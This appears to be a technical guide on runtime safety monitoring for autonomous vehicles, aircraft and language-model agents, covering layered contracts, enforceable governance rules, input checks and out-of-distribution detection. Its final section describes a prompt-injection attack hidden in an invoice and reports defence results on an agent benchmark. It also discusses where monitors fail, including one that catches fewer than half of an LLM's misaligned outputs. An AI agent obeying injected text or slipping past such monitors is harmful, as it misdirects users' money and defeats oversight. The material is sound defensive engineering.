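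The report also classifies systems by how the AI affects safety. At usage level A1, AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function, so existing safety methods are enough for any kind of AI. The distinction matters most for AI in the report's Class III, for which no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. The report offers designers a way to use Class III AI only at level D.

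If the shuttle has a backup guard with its own sensor, the model would be at level C, since its mistakes determine how often the guard brakes. If the safety claim rests on a rule checker that uses the model's perception output, the perception software becomes part of the safety function and probably belongs at A1. The same model would then need much stronger evidence, only because the checker depends on it for information instead of having its own sensor.

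The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, lets designers divide a strict requirement between two parts of a system. It uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. According to BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the British edition of the standard's ninth part, the level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. *ASIL decomposition* replaces one requirement with two redundant ones, which can each have a lower level. For example, designers can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or keep ASIL D for one element and give the other no safety rating.

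According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the split is valid only if each of the two requirements achieves the safety goal by itself and the elements that carry them are sufficiently independent. If the elements are not independent enough, both keep the original level. An uneven split between an unrated model and an ASIL D guard fails the first condition if the guard is an emergency brake that responds only to solid objects ahead, because that brake cannot achieve the goal "never hit a pedestrian" by itself. The brake could carry a narrower requirement, such as not driving into a solid object in the shuttle's lane, but the designers would have to cover the other cases another way.

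*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, explains that decomposition addresses systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and is not meant to relax the requirements for random hardware faults. Decomposition therefore does not work like multiplying two failure probabilities. The paper adds that companies have applied the method in ways that do not fully match the standard's intent. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) notes that the two elements nearly always have different designs, but that a car usually has only one battery. Two differently designed elements can therefore still lose power together.

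### A three-layer proposal for language-model agents

A shuttle's contracts deal mostly with distances and times, but an agent that runs on a language model receives its instructions in ordinary language. Those instructions may be ambiguous or forbidden, and the world may have changed by the time the agent acts. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for such agents, divided by when the necessary information becomes available.

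In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot in a home for elderly people to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and leave them undisturbed during rest periods. The language model turns this request into a plan.

The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot has observed anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, sends the robot into a room during rest hours or takes it through a bathroom with its cameras on. The *operational layer* then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in present conditions, and with how much autonomy. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The *functional layer* works continuously while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor and limits the force of the arm that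 hands over the water.

The argument for separating them starts from two runs of the same plan. Room 15 is free in one run, but a clinical procedure is in progress there in the other. A check that uses only the plan must return the same result for both, although only the first is safe. Two runs can also begin with identical sensor readings, but in one of them a resident walks into the robot's path ten seconds later. No check completed before the robot moves can distinguish these two runs.

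Contracts connect the layers. The user layer assumes that the request came from an authorised person and guarantees that the plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no policy. The operational layer assumes that this guarantee holds, and guarantees that the robot stays within approved conditions and keeps to the speed limit. The functional layer relies on that to guarantee that the robot will not collide with anyone. If a lower layer cannot keep its guarantee, as happens when someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, it reports upward and the agent makes a new plan.

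The chain has the same weak point as the shuttle's table because the operational layer evaluates an *estimate* of the world. It gives identical estimates identical verdicts, which helps auditors, but if the robot's perception misses the procedure in Room 15, the layer will consistently approve the visit. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict may be unreliable when conditions drift from those used for certification.

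### What three guarantees are worth together

Bensalem and colleagues attach a probability to each guarantee, because nobody can promise that a language model's plan will always be correct. Suppose that each of the three guarantees holds on 99 percent of tasks and so fails on 1 percent. In the worst case the failures never coincide, and at least one guarantee fails on 3 percent of tasks. Therefore

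P(all three hold) ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

The result holds whether or not the failures are independent. The probability would be 0.99³, or about 0.9703, if they were independent, and 0.99 if they always coincided. Independence makes little difference here because the task is safe only if every guarantee holds. It matters far more for redundant guards, where one success is enough. Two guards that each miss one danger in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million if they failed independently, but could miss one in 10,000 if they missed the same dangers.

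The probability that all three guarantees hold can also be calculated exactly, by multiplying the probability that the first holds, the probability that the second holds when the first does, and the probability that the third holds when both of the others do. The result can be higher than the lower bound if early checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, Bensalem and colleagues get a lower bound of 0.77. If early filtering raises the second and third values to 0.94 and 0.96, as they then suppose, the exact formula gives 0.857.

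Their table of results presents an upper bound as a tighter lower bound. The formula adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which leaves tasks on which all three layers fail out of the failure count. It gives 0.830, while the exact probability from the same inputs is 0.826. A safety case that relied on this formula would claim too much, so designers should use the simple sum.

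Even at 0.97, a robot that did 20 tasks a day could break one of its guarantees about four times a week. It is also hard to justify 0.99 for any layer. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply, and a new version of the language model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues say their formulas are a target for certification and cannot yet be used as certificates.

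### Whether three layers are "structurally required"

The claim in the paper's title rests on three premises: the agent's permission to carry out the plan must be settled before anyone observes the world, whether the world is fit for the plan depends on observation, and whether the movement is safe depends on what happens during it. Bensalem and colleagues argue that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either violates one of these premises or reproduces the three stages inside a single component.

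The two runs in Room 15, which had different conditions, show that no filter on instructions or plans can be enough. Some checks must wait for sensor data, and others must continue while the agent acts.

The first premise is too strong, though. The reason given for it is that physical actions are often irreversible. That justifies checking permission before acting, but not necessarily before looking. The robot could observe the corridor and the rooms, check policy and conditions together, and then move. Some policies require looking first, since a robot told not to disturb a sleeping resident has to find out whether she is asleep. The premise does hold where looking is itself the problem, as with the cameras in the bathroom.

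The other two premises exclude worst-case limits, which Bensalem and colleagues consider too conservative to be practical. Yet automatic train protection and a drone's block of airspace both rely on worst-case limits. Whether such a limit is too restrictive depends on the job. An agent that only edits documents has no physical movement to control, so it is unclear what the functional layer would do for it.

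The exception for designs that reproduce the three stages internally also makes the claim very hard to refute. If someone built a single component that checked permission, conditions and movement in turn, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. They have a good reason to prefer visible boundaries, since auditors can then test each stage separately, but that does not prove that one component could not do the work. Their own layers also overlap somewhat, because the operational layer keeps checking conditions while the robot moves.

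It follows only that a layer cannot establish a guarantee before it has the information the guarantee depends on, which falls short of "structurally required." Designers can apply this test to every row of a contract table. The shuttle's operator can confirm before departure that the shuttle is allowed on its route, but the intake layer has to keep checking the weather throughout the journey. No layer can guarantee anything about the pedestrian behind the parked van until a sensor can detect her, unless the shuttle slows down in case someone is there.

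## Turn governance requirements into conditions a layer can enforce

A *governance property* is a requirement on the running system that comes from a law, a policy or an accountable owner instead of from hazard analysis. Examples are "a person must approve payments above a limit", for an AI agent that pays a company's bills, and "the shuttle must give way to emergency vehicles". No layer can test either requirement until designers specify the event that triggers it, the information needed to judge whether it is met, when that information is available, and the response.

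The wording of a requirement determines how much work it takes to turn it into an enforceable condition. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving driverless vehicles include an easy case and a hard one in a single sentence about how a vehicle should stop when it can no longer drive itself. The vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², a limit that a rule checker can test directly. It should also stop "in the safest possible place", which no checker can test until somebody decides what makes one place safer than another.

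### Two requirements, step by step

A first attempt at the two examples might look like this.

| | Payment approval | Giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent submits a payment of more than €10,000 | A vehicle with flashing lights or a siren comes within 100 metres |
| Information | Amount, payee, and a record of who approved this payment | The vehicle's position, direction and signals, and the free space at the kerb |
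| Moment | Just before the instruction goes to the bank | As soon as sensors can detect the lights or siren |
| Response | Hold the payment and ask an approver; cancel it after two days without an answer | Pull over at the next gap and wait until the vehicle has passed |

The payment rule is the easier one because all the information it needs is already in computer records. The check has to take place when the money is sent, since the amount can change after the agent drafts its plan. The approval also has to name the amount and the payee and work only once, or an approval meant for a caterer could release the same sum to someone else. A lack of response must never count as approval.

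For the shuttle, the information has to come from the street. Suppose an ambulance approaches from behind at 20 m/s while the shuttle travels at 8 m/s. If the shuttle detects it 100 metres away, it has about eight seconds and 67 metres of street to find a gap. At 30 metres, it has at most 2.5 seconds, roughly the time it needs just to stop. Stopping may also be the wrong response, because a shuttle standing in a single lane blocks the ambulance.

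Real driverless vehicles have trouble with this. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers that it had found a clear pattern of the vehicles interfering with first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones.

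It is easy to define the event too narrowly. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a robotaxi in San Francisco that tried to get around police cars performing a traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. A rule about emergency vehicles approaching from behind would not cover this case, since the police cars were in front.

Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can make part of the problem easier by sending companies an electronic notice that closes an area. Driverless vehicles may not enter the area, and those already inside must leave. The intake layer can authenticate the notice, and the rule checker can compare the closed area with the shuttle's position, so neither has to recognise a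 fire engine. The shuttle still has to detect an ambulance on its way to a call by itself, because there is no closed area around the ambulance.

Even this rule needs interpretation. Companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of the notice, and an engineer has to know whether the company must only send the order in that time or whether every vehicle must also be out. On the stricter reading, the shuttle could not always clear a large area, because it could travel at most 960 metres in two minutes.

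### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some requirements resist translation however carefully designers word them. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far in this run. It does not know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

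- The policy judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. The term is broader than everyday safety. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this with two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halt the program if it tries to send anything in the second state. The payment rule works similarly, with a list of unused approvals as the state.

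Several monitors that each enforce one safety property together enforce all of them, so designers can divide a long policy among the layers. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the policy requires, but it will then block some acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, a monitor could satisfy every safety property on the list by never letting the shuttle leave the depot.

"The supplier delivers after we pay" is not a safety property, because no finite run can prove a violation. However long the company has waited, the supplier could still deliver tomorrow. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but not always preventable. For example, California requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. A monitor can detect a late answer but can't prevent one by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. Schneider uses this kind of limit to show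 that even some safety properties are unenforceable. The shuttle's designers could instead enforce an earlier condition, such as keeping each shuttle in the depot until a remote operator has answered a test call. This would make a late answer less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* defines *edit automata*, monitors that can insert or suppress actions while a program continues, as well as halt it. The shuttle's rule checker does this when it substitutes a lower speed. In the delivery example, the monitor could hold the company's payment until the goods arrive and then release it, so that no run ends with money spent and nothing delivered. But a monitor can insert only actions it is able to perform, so it can send an approval request but cannot decide on the approver's behalf.

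Fairness across many decisions is even harder to enforce. Suppose a model decides loan applications, and the policy is that an applicant's ethnicity must not influence the answer. Testing this requires another run to find out what answer the same person would have received with a different ethnicity. Schneider excludes policies on information flow for the same reason. Hiding the ethnicity field from the model is not enough, since a postcode can reveal much of the same information.

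Alternatively, the policy might require approval rates for two equally qualified groups to stay within five percentage points of each other. It seems better to check this by auditing a large batch of decisions and having someone correct or withdraw the model if the gap is too wide. A monitor can count approvals and block any decision that would widen the gap too far, but one applicant's loan could then depend on who else had applied that morning, which would be unfair to that applicant.

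### How a condition can miss its purpose

A layer can enforce a condition perfectly without meeting the requirement behind it. If the agent needs to spend €27,000, it can make three payments of €9,000, and each will pass a check on single payments. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when a supplier sends three invoices. A running total for each payee over 30 days would catch the split because the monitor would check past payments as well as the latest one, but it would also stop some ordinary repeat orders.

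Money can also leave by other routes. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, including those deep in the system. For payments, the definition might have to include refunds, gift cards and prepaid subscriptions. It should also cover a change to an approved supplier's bank details, which moves no money but redirects every later payment.

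Someone can also approve a request without reviewing it. The monitor only checks that a record of approval exists, so a person who approves 200 requests in ten minutes creates 200 valid records. A layer can reject approvals that arrive before anyone could have opened the invoice, and can require that the approver is not the requester. The company can also mix in requests it knows to be wrong and count how many the approver catches. These measures make careless approval harder, but none proves that a person thought about a particular payment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective.

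Often the condition measures a proxy. The €10,000 limit is a proxy for risk, but a €50,000 tax bill may be routine, while a €3,000 payment to an account opened yesterday may be fraud. California's planned fines for robotaxi companies also use a proxy. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the fines apply when a vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold is reasonable for a fine because it leaves little room for dispute, but it would be a terrible design target because even a ten-minute delay to an ambulance can be fatal.

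### Allowed steps that add up to a failed mission

The shuttle could also obey every rule at every step and still fail at its job, for example by making so many permitted detours that its battery runs out in the middle of the street. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested in a driving simulator whether a monitor could prevent such failures.

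Their simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They corrupted its high-level commands so that it would skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted region or waste fuel, even if it hit nothing. For each command, their monitor predicted the car's movement and the mission's progress over the next several steps. It accepted the command only if the car would keep a safe distance throughout and could still complete the mission. Otherwise, a fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

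They ran each arrangement 108 times. These are five of the six they compared.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Driving safety only, Simplex design | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety only, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
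| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The zeros for the driving-safety monitors are unsurprising, because those monitors had no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or budgets. The monitor in the fourth row had the mission rules, detected 41 percent of the faults and called the fallback 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than without a monitor. By the time a rule was visibly broken, it was often too late to recover. Looking further ahead helped up to a point. With the full monitor, the car completed 52 percent of missions at one step of lookahead, 72 percent at four and 73 percent at eight.

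In Schneider's terms, "the mission can still succeed within the remaining budget" is a safety property, unlike "the mission will succeed", because once success within the budget becomes impossible, it stays impossible. However, the monitor's verdict is only as good as its predictions.

The result also held for a learned driving policy, though in only 36 runs per arrangement. The full monitor raised the share of missions completed from 28 to 75 percent, while the share with a driving-safety monitor was 25 percent. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Without injected faults, the monitor rejected 8 percent of good commands when looking four steps ahead, 11 percent at six and 2 percent at eight. All the completion rates in that test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests it used very few runs.

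Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 runs in which the full monitor failed to save the mission. The fallback had activated in all 30, and 24 involved an ordinary driving-safety failure. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine. Better detection alone would have rescued few of these missions, because the response was too weak. The fallback could only slow the car and keep it in its lane, so the car could not return to a checkpoint it had missed.

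### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains some governance requirements that a layer can enforce and some that it cannot. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.

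Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. They may achieve this through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans (European Commission, *Article 15*). Recital 75, an explanatory note to the Act, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when a system leaves its predetermined boundaries (reproduced by DATUREX). That is close to the shuttle's intake layer and fallback. But unlike the aviation rules, "as resilient as possible" gives engineers no failure rate to design for. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article.

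Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will assess compliance. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

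The shuttle falls mainly under vehicle law. Under Article 109 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*), future vehicle rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account, so Articles 14 and 15 apply to the shuttle only indirectly. The payment agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, and its approval rule would come from company policy.

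An architecture can enforce some of these duties, but each leaves work for an organisation.

| Duty | What a layer can enforce | What needs an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system in a safe state | The stop command bypasses the model and triggers the fallback | Somebody on duty who knows when to use it |
| Disregard or reverse an output | The output has no effect until a person accepts it, where there is time to wait | Staff with the authority to refuse, and managers who accept the delay |
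| Have two people verify a biometric identification | No action without confirmations from two different accounts | Two competent people who reach their own conclusions |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Very little, beyond warnings and test cases | Training, and enough time for each decision |
| Withstand errors and faults | Detection of specified faults and a switch to the fallback | Deciding which faults to specify, and maintaining the equipment |

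The two-person rule is the easiest to translate because it specifies an event and the number of confirmations required. It has exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The second person may copy the first person's answer. A layer could hide that answer until the second person has decided, but it cannot stop the two from talking.

Automation bias is at the other end of the scale. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers (the companies that supply a system), does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The shuttle's manufacturer can give the remote operator a clear display and a stop control, but the transport company decides how many shuttles the operator must supervise at once and whether stopping one without good reason counts against the operator.

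## Check the data before the model uses them

The intake layer controls which data reach the model and the rule checker. It can reject readings that are forged, damaged, impossible, stale or contradictory, though a reading can pass every test and still be false.

### Seven checks on one sensor

Suppose the shuttle's forward range sensor measures the distance to the nearest solid object, up to 60 metres away, and sends 20 readings a second.

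| Check | Test on the range sensor | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The message carries a code made with a secret key, and a counter that always rises | Forged, altered or replayed messages | A genuine sensor that measures wrongly |
| Format | One distance in metres, a time and a status flag | Damaged or incomplete messages | A well-formed wrong number |
| Range | The distance is between 0 and 60 metres | Impossible values, such as −3 | 40 metres when the truth is 9 |
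| Rate of change | A sudden increase must last for three readings | Brief false reports of a clear road | A slow drift |
| Age | The reading is at most 0.1 seconds old | Delayed data | An old measurement with a new time stamp |
| Agreement | A second range sensor gives a similar distance | A fault in one sensor | Mud or fog that affects both |
| Operational design domain | Place, rain and light are within the approved limits | Use in conditions nobody approved | A rare danger in fine weather |

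Authenticity comes first because an attacker who can forge messages can make them pass most of the other checks.

The rate-of-change check needs the most care. At 8 m/s, the distance to a parked car shrinks by 0.4 metres between readings, so a drop from 40 metres to 9 looks like a fault, but it also happens when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The check should therefore accept sudden decreases at once and delay only sudden increases, because a falsely long distance could kill somebody, while a falsely short one makes the shuttle brake unnecessarily.

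Designers also have to decide what the system uses after it rejects a reading. Even briefly reusing the last good value could be dangerous for the shuttle. An Airbus held its last good value for 1.2 seconds, and in that time the shuttle would travel 9.6 metres, nearly its whole stopping distance.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet, when it suddenly pitched nose-down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, traced the dive to bad data from one of three units that supplied the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

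The flight computers already had most of the checks in the table. They ignored data that a unit had marked invalid, compared the three units' values 25 times a second, and limited how fast the value they used could change. If one unit's value differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values. They treated angle of attack differently because two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. In a sideslip, those two could both be wrong and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. If either deviated too far, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

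The flaw was that when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the current average once, without the rate limit and without comparing the sensors. A spike from unit 1 started the hold but was too short for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present when the hold ended, so the computers averaged a false 50.6° with a true 2.3° and got about 26°, which would mean a stall. They moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down, and for almost two seconds the captain's stick had no effect.

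A format check could not have caught many of these spikes, because the unit had attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit had also marked its inertial data invalid but kept marking its air data valid. A stricter intake layer might have treated all of the unit's data as suspect after that first warning.

Reviews, simulations and a safety assessment had all missed the flaw, and this was its only known effect on a flight in more than 28 million hours. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the algorithm so bad data from any one unit cannot affect it. Better input checks would not prevent every such dive. An A320's dive in October 2025 probably began with corruption inside a flight computer, according to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*.

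The shuttle's designers should test how each check returns to normal as thoroughly as they test how it rejects bad data. They should also test repeated faults at awkward intervals.

### Approved conditions and familiar data

Conventional software can check most of an operational design domain, because people wrote the domain down as a list of conditions, but the check may still be incomplete. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, Uber's self-driving test cars could start driving themselves only on mapped routes. The company also ruled out heavy rain and snow, but left the person in the driver's seat to enforce that.

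The approved conditions may also differ from those in the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used a public set of images for training a model to find runways during landing. Only 64 percent of the training images fell within the approach path that the researchers had specified, so they discarded the rest.

*Out-of-distribution detection* estimates whether an input resembles the training data. A detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The detector in the landing study measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set.

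The researchers tested this detector and two other monitors on 2,212 simulated images of new runways. The second monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approved approach, and the third compared values inside the model with those from its correct answers in training. By a strict standard for locating the runway, the model was wrong on 20 percent of the images, a rate calculated from the published results.

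| Monitor | Model errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approved approach | 77% | 20% |
| Resemblance to training data | 80% | 19% |
| Model's internal values | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 52% | 39% |

The out-of-distribution detector caught 20 percent of the errors and rejected 19 percent of the correct results. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have worked about as well. The detector was deliberately simple, but a better one would have the same basic problem, because an image's resemblance to the training data is only a rough guide to whether the model's answer is right.

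A detector that screens out unfamiliar images can reject ones the model would handle correctly. When the researchers added thick artificial fog, the model still handled 71 percent of the images correctly, but the detector rejected 94 percent of those. The detector can also accept images that the model gets wrong, and these accounted for four out of five errors in the original test. A model can fail on an ordinary-looking image for reasons nobody can identify, or because an attacker has altered it too subtly for a person to notice.

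### How many alarms a system can tolerate

Researchers often set a detector to catch 95 percent of anomalies and then report its false alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that at that setting, a detector with no information has a false alarm rate of about 95 percent. For a machine in service, it is more useful to set a tolerable false alarm rate and measure what share of anomalies the detector catches.

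*RAPT* (2026), an anomaly detector for humanoid robots, takes this approach. With false alarms allowed in 0.5 percent of episodes (complete runs of a task), its detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. Its lead was smaller on the usual overall score, which averages over impractical thresholds.

The figures for language models are worse. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model for detecting misaligned behaviour. With false alarms on 1 percent of harmless cases, it caught 38.8 percent of the misaligned ones. Adding two out-of-distribution detectors raised this to 44.8 percent, still less than half.

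With a camera that takes ten images a second, even a 1 percent rate would give the shuttle 360 false alarms an hour. The intake layer could wait for five unusual images in a row before reacting, but the shuttle would travel more than 3 metres during that time. It seems better for the shuttle to slow down when an image is unfamiliar and to stop fully only on stronger evidence.

### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

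Two American designs show how these checks can work together on a fairly easy job. In each, a neural network uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft rolling along a runway has strayed from the centreline.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from Collins Aerospace, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up measured accelerations. The system continually selects the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. It usually selects GPS and can use the painted line to correct GPS drift. If both are unavailable, the acceleration monitor continues from the last good position.

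The system then predicts whether the aircraft will stay within its limits and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor helps the aircraft resume after a temporary slow or halt command by checking whether the camera image resembles the training data. This role suits a weak detector because the other monitors still keep the aircraft on the runway if the detector is wrong.

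To test the design, Collins deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes the second design, which comes from NASA. He and Schumann first used simulation to find where their networks failed, then turned the results into conditions for a monitor. The aircraft must be on an approved runway and start near the expected position. The camera image must be neither too dark nor too blurred. The network's output must stay within limits, without freezing or jumping. Most conditions allow short lapses, to avoid too many false alarms.

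One of He and Schumann's networks was trained only on images from nine in the morning. It worked acceptably in the morning and better around noon, despite the unfamiliar light. After about two in the afternoon it failed, because the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. They therefore allow the system to run only between 9:00 and 14:30. This limit is easy to enforce, but it uses the time of day as a proxy for the shadow, so the right hours would presumably change with the season and the direction of the runway.

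They also simulated dirt on the lens. The network that was better overall failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the weaker one was less sensitive to it. The monitor therefore switches to the weaker network when dirt appears in those areas.

Both designs benefit from a runway's painted line and known position. The shuttle's route is fixed, so it could use the same designs to stay in its lane, but no map shows where pedestrians are. Even for aircraft, Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

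### The changing labels in Tempe

In the Tempe, Arizona crash described earlier, the Uber car was on a mapped route in dry weather and its sensors reported no faults, so it would probably have passed the input checks above. The NTSB's reconstruction shows what the software did with the data on Elaine Herzberg, the woman walking her bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
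| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it treated Herzberg as a new object each time, even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software predicted that an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane.

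A monitor could have treated the changing labels as a warning without knowing which label was right, because something solid was close to the car's lane and the software could not classify it consistently. At 2.5 seconds before impact, after the label had changed several times, the car still had about 48 metres. It needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits.

The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second because Uber had designed it to wait in case of a false alarm. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. A rule checker that relied on the same predicted paths would have failed in the same way.

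### Separate instructions from content

A language-model agent has a further problem, because its instructions and its data both arrive as text. Suppose the payment agent opens a supplier's invoice that is authentic, recent and correctly formatted, but contains a hidden instruction to send the money to another account. If the agent follows it, the result is a successful *prompt injection*, in which an agent treats text it was only meant to read as a command.

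An attacker can get past a filter that looks for suspicious wording by rewording the sentence until it passes. Rewording doesn't affect *provenance labels*, which record where each piece of data came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) links these labels to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain how it works. On the invoice, it would go through four steps:

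1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, send the payment.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
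4. Before each sensitive action, a policy checks the labels. It can refuse to send money to an account number that came from an untrusted file.

The first two steps prevent the hidden sentence from adding an action to the plan, but it could still change the account number, so the labels and policies are also needed.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each. They also tested Randori, an agent they built.

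| System and model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | On | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 65% | 0 of 432 |

With the policies off, separating the two models alone stopped all but five of 622 attacks. Turning the policies on stopped those five too, but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The policies seem to add little protection for that loss on this benchmark, partly because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. A real attacker would concentrate on the other third, where the policies matter more.

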